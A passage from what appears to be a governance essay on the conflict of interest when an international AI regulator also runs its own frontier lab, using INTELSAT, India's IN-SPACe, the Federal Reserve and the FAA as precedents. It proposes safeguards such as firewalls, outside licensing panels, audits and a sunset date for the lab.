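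The approval rate is also misleading because the United States had restricted the private systems before INTELSAT considered them. An FCC official told GAO that the government had thought it needed to ban public connections to win approval from INTELSAT, which was opposing competition. The rate also leaves out any company that gave up before applying. A licensing regulator could similarly approve 95% of applications because developers had learned not to ask for anything that might threaten the regulator's own lab.

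PanAmSat waited about three years between applying to the FCC and getting its first approval from INTELSAT. But the FCC took 14 months of that, and PanAmSat also had to find a country willing to use its satellite, so INTELSAT may not have caused most of the delay. The FCC had no satellites of its own, yet it took more than five years on average to license the first two American companies with international systems of this kind. A slow decision is therefore weak evidence of unfairness unless the regulator's own projects move faster. INTELSAT's projects did move faster in one respect, because the FCC forwarded INTELSAT's requests for orbital positions within a day or two, while private companies had to wait for a review.

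Companies also had to give INTELSAT business information that they told GAO was sensitive. COMSAT denied that the information could help INTELSAT compete with them. GAO does not report that INTELSAT misused it, but a company might reasonably have worried that it would. A satellite company's traffic forecast mainly revealed its plans. An AI developer would have more to lose, because its filings could reveal how to build its model.

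Competition developed faster where the restrictions were lighter. By 1996 broadcasters had a choice of satellite systems for television within a region, while INTELSAT's main competition for telephone calls came from undersea fibre-optic cables. The ban on public connections probably explains part of this difference, but satellite calls also had echoes and a half-second delay, so telephone companies would have preferred cables anyway.

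INTELSAT's treaty did not let it shut out its rivals, mainly because its findings were advisory and its most powerful member supported the rivals. The treaty did influence what they could offer in their early years. An AI regulator with the same attitude towards rivals could do much more damage, because its refusals would be binding. Its founders could at least leave out anything like the economic harm test, so that it could not legally refuse a licence in order to protect its own lab. But officials who still wanted to protect the lab would then have to present their reasons as safety concerns, and their real motive would be harder to detect than INTELSAT's open concern about its revenue.

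### Owners that controlled their own markets

A rival with INTELSAT's approval still needed permission from INTELSAT's owners in many countries. According to FCC data, 71% of those owners were also the authorities that decided on licences, radio frequencies, market access and similar matters. INTELSAT had 139 members, so this was the case in roughly 99 countries.

Competing satellite companies told GAO that some of these authorities allowed ground stations only if they served INTELSAT. Others charged very high fees for the small ground stations that private systems often used, refused to connect rivals to the telephone network, or denied them radio frequencies. These are nearly all the methods an AI regulator might use. But the companies had an interest in complaining, and GAO did not check each country's policies. Its report is therefore better evidence of a widespread conflict of interest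 than of how often the owners acted on it.

A similar problem could arise after a conversion if member states owned shares in the regulator's lab. Even a fair international regulator could not stop a national authority from denying a licensee electricity, data centres or permission to sell its model.

### India's space department

In India, one government department both runs a space programme and authorises its private rivals. The Department of Space oversees the space agency ISRO and owns NewSpace India Limited, which sells launches and satellite services. In 2020 the government created IN-SPACe, an autonomous agency within the same department, to promote and authorise private space companies.

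The *Indian Space Policy* (2023) requires government bodies as well as private companies to get authorisation from IN-SPACe. It also requires IN-SPACe to ensure a level playing field in the use of publicly funded facilities, and makes IN-SPACe's decisions binding on the operators of those facilities. This matters because a new rocket company may need ISRO's test stands and launch site, and ISRO could delay the company just by being busy.

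Private companies have been able to launch rockets from ISRO's launch centre at Sriharikota. Skyroot launched a small rocket to the edge of space from there in November 2022, and Agnikul launched one in May 2024. Both plan to carry small satellites into orbit, and ISRO developed its own rocket for that market. In 2025 Hindustan Aeronautics, a state-owned manufacturer, won the right to take over production of that rocket.

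These flights show that IN-SPACe does not simply block its department's competitors, but when Skyroot and Agnikul made them, neither had yet taken any orbital launch business from the department. A better test will come when a private company and NewSpace India want the same customer or launch date. Comparing how long each waits for authorisation, and which has to give way at the launch site, would show whether IN-SPACe treats them equally.

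## Whether safeguards can make a dual role acceptable

Safeguards could probably stop a regulator from exploiting its licensees' secrets or stalling their applications. They would be much less effective against biased judgements of safety, which are harder to prove. The most important safeguard is therefore to have somebody else license the regulator's own models.

Two American agencies have combined similar roles for decades. The Federal Reserve runs payment services that compete with a company owned by large banks, including some that the Fed supervises, and the Fed's record is fairly good. The Federal Aviation Administration runs air traffic control and also oversees its safety, and the agency's record is more disputed.

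### What each safeguard can do

A firewall between the licensing office and the lab protects licensees' confidential filings. It is weakest at the top, because the head of the regulator manages both sides. Information can also cross it when people change jobs, or when an emergency gives the lab's engineers a good reason to examine a licensee's model. Access logs would show who opened a file but not what they told a colleague afterwards. The lab could deposit its research plans with an outside auditor every month. If it later used a method that a licensee had disclosed, the auditor could check whether the lab had thought of it first.

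Separate budgets and leadership protect licensing officials from a manager who needs the lab to succeed. Separate offices are not enough, since the AEC's regulatory staff had their own building but still depended on Milton Shaw's division for safety research. Separate budgets can also fail if finance ministries treat them as one total and cut inspections to pay for chips, but published accounts would expose this. Pressure on officials' careers is harder to see, though an auditor could check whether those who ruled against the lab were promoted as often as their colleagues.

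A ban on commercial sales removes the profit motive. Auditors could easily find an ordinary sale, but the regulator might give its model to member governments for free, which would also take customers from licensees. Auditors would find this by measuring how much of the lab's computing serves outside users. If hospitals were to use the public model while a licensee's was suspended, the ban would need an exception, and someone outside the regulator should decide when it applies.

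Performance standards reduce bias toward particular designs, but officials still choose what to measure. It would be a warning sign if models built like the regulator's own usually passed while most others needed exemptions.

Deadlines for licence decisions are meant to prevent delay, but there must also be a rule for what happens when one is missed. Automatic approval would be reckless for a frontier model, and automatic refusal would reward slow officials. The treaty could instead send overdue cases to an outside body. Officials might still stop the clock, as INTELSAT could, so the regulator should publish the total time for each application, including pauses. Suppose that in one year licensees submit 20 models and the regulator's own lab submits two. If ownership made no difference, the lab's applications would be the two fastest of the 22 in only one such year out of 231, on average.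 That result would justify an inquiry, although the lab's staff might just know how to write a good application.

Appeal to an outside court lets a licensee challenge an unfair refusal. But judges who cannot assess the tests may accept the officials' account of them, and a ruling after six months is of little use if competitors release new models every two months. If few appeals succeed, that could mean the regulator decides well or that the judges defer to it. To find out which, the court could have independent experts re-examine a random sample of refusals.

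Appeals from refused applicants would not correct leniency towards the regulator's own lab, because the lab would never appeal against its own approval. Member states and licensees could be given the right to challenge such approvals, but they would need to see the evidence behind them.

### Who licenses the licensor

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that licensing oneself is not licensing, just as a football team cannot referee its own match. He is writing about AI companies that oversee their own models, but the argument applies even more strongly to a regulator that runs a full lab. The argument is partly about words, and an internal review may catch a dangerous mistake whether or not it is called licensing, but a licence that the lab issues to itself gives outsiders no new reason to trust the lab.

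Sawaf also points out that outside oversight works in drug approval and financial auditing because the overseer can inspect the process. The body that licensed the regulator's lab would need the same access to weights, training records and staff that the regulator demands from its licensees. It would also need a way to enforce a refusal. The treaty could require members to use kill switches like those in Forethought's plan if the lab trained a model without a licence.

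Three kinds of body could do the licensing. The comparison below is an inference, since the consortium designs do not discuss it.

| Licensing body | Main advantage | How it could fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second international body | Permanent staff who get to know the lab | It has only one lab to license, so it may lose good staff or grow too close to the lab | It never refuses or imposes a costly condition |
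| Panel of national regulators | Several teams that already test models | Governments favour their own companies, or a lab they partly own | Votes follow national interests |
| Independent tribunal | Experience with conflicts of interest and fair procedure | It is slow and sees only the evidence that others bring | Its rulings repeat one side's technical claims |

A panel seems best for the technical decision because countries could contribute experienced testers such as AISI. Suppose each of five national regulators has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority wrongly approves it is about 6%. If all five rely on the lab's own tests, that chance could be close to 20%, so each regulator should run some tests of its own.

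The panel's worst weakness is probably that a national regulator might approve the lab's model in the hope that the international regulator would approve companies from its own country in return. Countries with no stake in the lab or a licensee would make safer members, but they would often have less expertise. A tribunal could remove members with a conflict of interest and hear complaints about procedure, while leaving the testing to the panel.

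The panel could also help measure the regulator's bias. Each time the lab applied for a licence, the panel and the regulator would separately estimate the risk of the lab's model and of two licensees' models. If they agreed about the licensees but the regulator rated its own model less risky than the panel did, that might be an honest disagreement. The same result for six models in a row would be hard to attribute to chance, because two unbiased bodies would produce that pattern only once in 64 attempts.

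### The Federal Reserve competes with companies it oversees

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has 12 regional Reserve Banks that supervise banks and also sell them payment services, including check clearing, wire transfers and batch processing of smaller electronic payments. In electronic payments they compete with The Clearing House, which some of the largest American banks own.

The Fed first processed electronic batches for the government free of charge and later offered the service to banks well below cost, according to the Cato Institute's *Fed Impeding Real-Time Check Clearance*. Cato criticizes the Fed's role, but Congress shared some of its concern. The Monetary Control Act of 1980 required the Fed's prices to cover all direct and indirect costs over the long run. They must also cover the taxes and financing costs a private company would have paid and the profit it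 would have earned. The Fed calls this imputed amount the private-sector adjustment factor.

In 2024 the Reserve Banks' established services had expenses of $464.2 million and a target profit of $9.7 million, so they needed $473.9 million to comply fully. They took in $524.3 million, or 110.6% of that amount, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bank Services* (2025). From 2015 to 2024 they recovered 103.5% of their expenses and target profit.

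The rule makes it hard for the Fed to undercut rivals with a subsidy, but the Fed chooses how to calculate the imputed amount. In 2005 it replaced an average of three financial models with one simpler model, which cut that year's amount from $161 million to $90.8 million, according to GAO's *Payment Services* (2016). The difference was about 8% of the year's revenue from the three main services. Three finance experts told GAO that the Fed's method was reasonable. But for an AI lab with $100 billion of chips and buildings, raising the assumed return from 10% to 12% would add $2 billion a year to the revenue it had to earn.

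GAO found that the cost accounts were generally well designed, but no outside firm had tested them in detail since 1984. The Fed also left out some costs that its competitors bore, such as planning how to wind down after a failure. The Clearing House estimated that new risk standards had raised its operating costs by 10%. According to the web page for GAO's *Payment Services*, the accounting firm Deloitte tested the Fed's methods and approved them in January 2018, but the Fed decided it had no practical way to impute the missing costs.

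The Fed also has a firewall. Under standards from 1984, staff who run payment services may not supervise banks, although a Reserve Bank's president and first vice president may be responsible for both. Supervisors may share confidential information with payments staff for a few purposes, such as protecting the Reserve Bank's assets, if senior managers approve. In 2015, sales staff suggested connecting the payments computer system more closely to other departments' systems, and colleagues had to be reminded in a memo that the systems were separate on purpose. Evidently, people can put pressure on a firewall just to make their work more convenient.

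GAO (2000) examined these conflicts of interest on Congress's orders and found no evidence that the separation was inadequate. Of the 12 competitors and 12 customers GAO interviewed for its 2016 review, nine competitors and ten customers had no concerns about the Fed's multiple roles. One competitor said Fed staff had told banks that sending too few payments through either network could become a supervisory issue. Another institution said payments staff had hinted at bad consequences when it moved its check business elsewhere. The Fed later became its main supervisor and, the institution said, treated it properly. These allegations were about conversations, which access logs would not record. The Fed could not resolve a similar complaint from a rival because it had too few details.

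### FedNow and the rule on costs

FedNow, the instant payment service that the Fed launched in July 2023, is a harder test of the pricing rule. The Federal Reserve Board usually measures cost recovery over ten years, but it has left FedNow out of that calculation and expects the service to take longer to recover its costs. The Board forecast operating expenses of $235.1 million for FedNow in 2025. Banks pay no participation fee, and their first 2,500 transactions each month are free. FedNow handled about 5.1 million transactions from January to August 2025, so at the forecast rate of spending, each one cost roughly $30.

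A private network would also lose money at first, and charging the full cost immediately would drive customers away. But a private company has to persuade its investors to accept the losses, whereas the Fed decides for itself when a service is mature enough for the usual test.

FedNow has not driven out its rival so far. Wang and Phan (2026), in *FedNow and the Development of U.S. Fast Payments*, report that it handled 2.73 million transactions in the first quarter of 2026, against 128 million for The Clearing House's RTP, which started in 2017. Wang and Phan, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, argue that FedNow helps keep prices down and gives the country a backup network. GAO had already found that competition from the Fed lowered many customers' costs. One company told GAO that most large banks tried to stay about 10% below the Fed's prices. If an AI lab could not sell its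 models, it would avoid the conflict of interest, but customers would lose the benefit of this competition.

The Fed also decides who may use its payment services. In May, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) encouraged Reserve Banks to pause decisions on one category of applicant while it finished a new policy, saying the pause would make decisions more consistent. These applicants want to become the Fed's customers, so the pause is not evidence that the Fed holds back rivals. But an AI regulator could use a similar pause to delay a licensee, so its deadlines should apply even while it rewrites its rules.

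### The FAA oversees its own air traffic control

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization directs aircraft, and another FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, checks that organization's safety through audits, inspections and investigations. The FAA has no rival in air traffic control, so this case is only about whether an agency can be strict with itself.

In *Fixing FAA's Safety Conflict*, Poole (2026) argues that the FAA treats its own staff more leniently than the people it regulates. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the FAA made a large effort to revise the rules on pilot fatigue. It made no such effort for controllers after a crash in Kentucky, although Poole says investigators had found that controller fatigue was a factor. When an airliner flew past its destination, Minneapolis, in 2009, the FAA suspended the pilots' licences. Poole found no record of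 action over the controllers, who took more than an hour to alert the military instead of the required ten minutes.

Poole has campaigned to separate air traffic control from the FAA since 1982, and he chose these examples to support his case. He does not compare accident rates in countries that did and did not separate the two roles. But the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, also recommended separation in 2001, and most developed countries have adopted it. Poole quotes the aviation researchers Clinton Oster and John Strong, who argue that two separate organisations would face the same trade-offs between safety and capacity but would have to debate them more openly. An AI regulator's lab would face similar trade-offs between safety and capability.

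The FAA has tried to strengthen its internal office. In December 2023, on the advice of an independent review team, it gave the office's head a direct line to the Administrator (FAA, 2023). The FAA's *Air Traffic Safety Oversight* (2024) then set out each side's responsibilities. A reorganisation in January 2026 put safety oversight and certification under the deputy administrator, according to AIN's *FAA Reorg Creates SMS, AAM Units, Streamlines Activities* (2026). The FAA is also creating an office to run one safety management system for the whole agency. This should make data easier to share, but if operators and overseers measure risk in the same way, they may also overlook the same things.

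In April 2026 the FAA listed acting officials as heads of the oversight service and two of its divisions. Temporary heads may find it harder to confront a much larger part of the agency, although the reorganisation could explain the vacancies.

Outside doubts about the FAA's oversight of its own air traffic service grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The FAA has since changed or closed some helicopter routes. Gallagher (2025), an insurance broker, credits the Air Traffic Organization with many safety programmes but concludes that it needs more effective oversight. One collision cannot show that a separate regulator would have done better.

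The arrangement's long life is weak evidence that it works. Bills to move air traffic control into a separate corporation passed a House committee in 2016 and 2018 but went no further, mainly because business and private flyers opposed them, according to Poole.

### Which conditions an AI regulator would share

The Fed's arrangement works partly because auditors can compare its prices with its costs. An AI lab's spending would be measurable too, so a similar rule could limit unfair pricing if the lab sold its models. But the regulator's most important estimate would be the probability that a model causes a disaster, which auditors could not check against financial accounts. The FAA's safety work is a closer match, though the agency has decades of experience with similar flights, while each new AI model may fail in a new way.

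Payment technology also changed slowly enough that the Fed could go more than 30 years without a detailed outside test of its accounts. An AI regulator could not wait that long, and a useful audit would probably have to cover every model the lab trained.

A higher authority is the hardest condition to reproduce. Congress wrote the Fed's pricing rule and ordered GAO's first review, and a committee chairman requested the second. Even this oversight leaves gaps. The American Action Forum's *The Federal Reserve's Automated Clearing House* criticizes the Fed's exemption from antitrust laws that bind its private competitors. An international regulator might be immune from lawsuits altogether, as INTELSAT was, and it would have no parliament above it.

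A treaty could fill part of this gap with a court open to licensees and an audit office that reviewed the regulator on a fixed schedule. It could also create an accident investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has criticised the FAA's supervision of its own operations. But the governments that controlled the regulator would probably also fund these bodies and appoint their members. Long fixed terms and guaranteed budgets would give them some protection from those governments.

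### A laboratory with an end date

Members might accept a dual role more readily if it were temporary. A full lab would be most useful just after the conversion, when the regulator's models would still be among the best and its licensees would have little experience. The treaty could later require the lab to shrink or become a separate organisation.

A committee of the Federal Reserve (1998) considered something similar. In one of its scenarios, a "Clearing Bank" would eventually become commercial and lose any privileged ties to the Fed, and the Fed would keep competition fair until then. The scenario set no deadline for this separation, so nobody could be held to one. The Fed still sells check services, although in December 2025 its Board asked for public comment on their future because people write fewer checks.

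The treaty could instead require the lab to end its frontier work once licensees matched its models, but the regulator could keep them from catching up by limiting their compute. Suppose the lab has to stop once two licensees come within 5 points of its best model on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and the regulator limits licensees to a third of the lab's compute. If more computing and better methods together increase effective compute at the frontier tenfold a year, the licensees will stay nearly six months behind (ln 3 / ln 10 = 0.48 years). With frontier scores rising 14 points a year, that is a gap of about 7 points, so the lab never has to stop.

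A fixed date is harder to manipulate, though it might arrive while the lab is doing something important for safety. The best rule is probably to end frontier work on that date or when licensees catch up, whichever comes first, and to have an outside body measure the licensees' progress.

Shrinking the lab's largest run in stages would make the date easier to meet. The limit could fall over five years from 100% of the largest licensed run to 40%, 16%, 6%, 2.5% and finally 1%, the cap for a safety lab. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, the lab could still double its largest run every year. It would fall behind without shutting down any computers, so managers would have less reason to resist. Some of the best researchers would still leave early for a licensee, and others might hurry to finish one last large model while the limit was high.

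The regulator would probably ask for more time. It could always point to an unfinished experiment or an alarming result from a licensee, and some of these reasons would be good. FedNow shows how easily a body can relax a timetable that it interprets itself, even for a sensible reason. The members should therefore make closure or separation the default. The lab's frontier licence, budget and chip leases could expire on the same day, and an extension could require a two-thirds vote, including a majority of the members with no share in the lab. The members should limit each extension to a year at most and specify the work the lab has to finish, so that they can check whether it did before they vote again.
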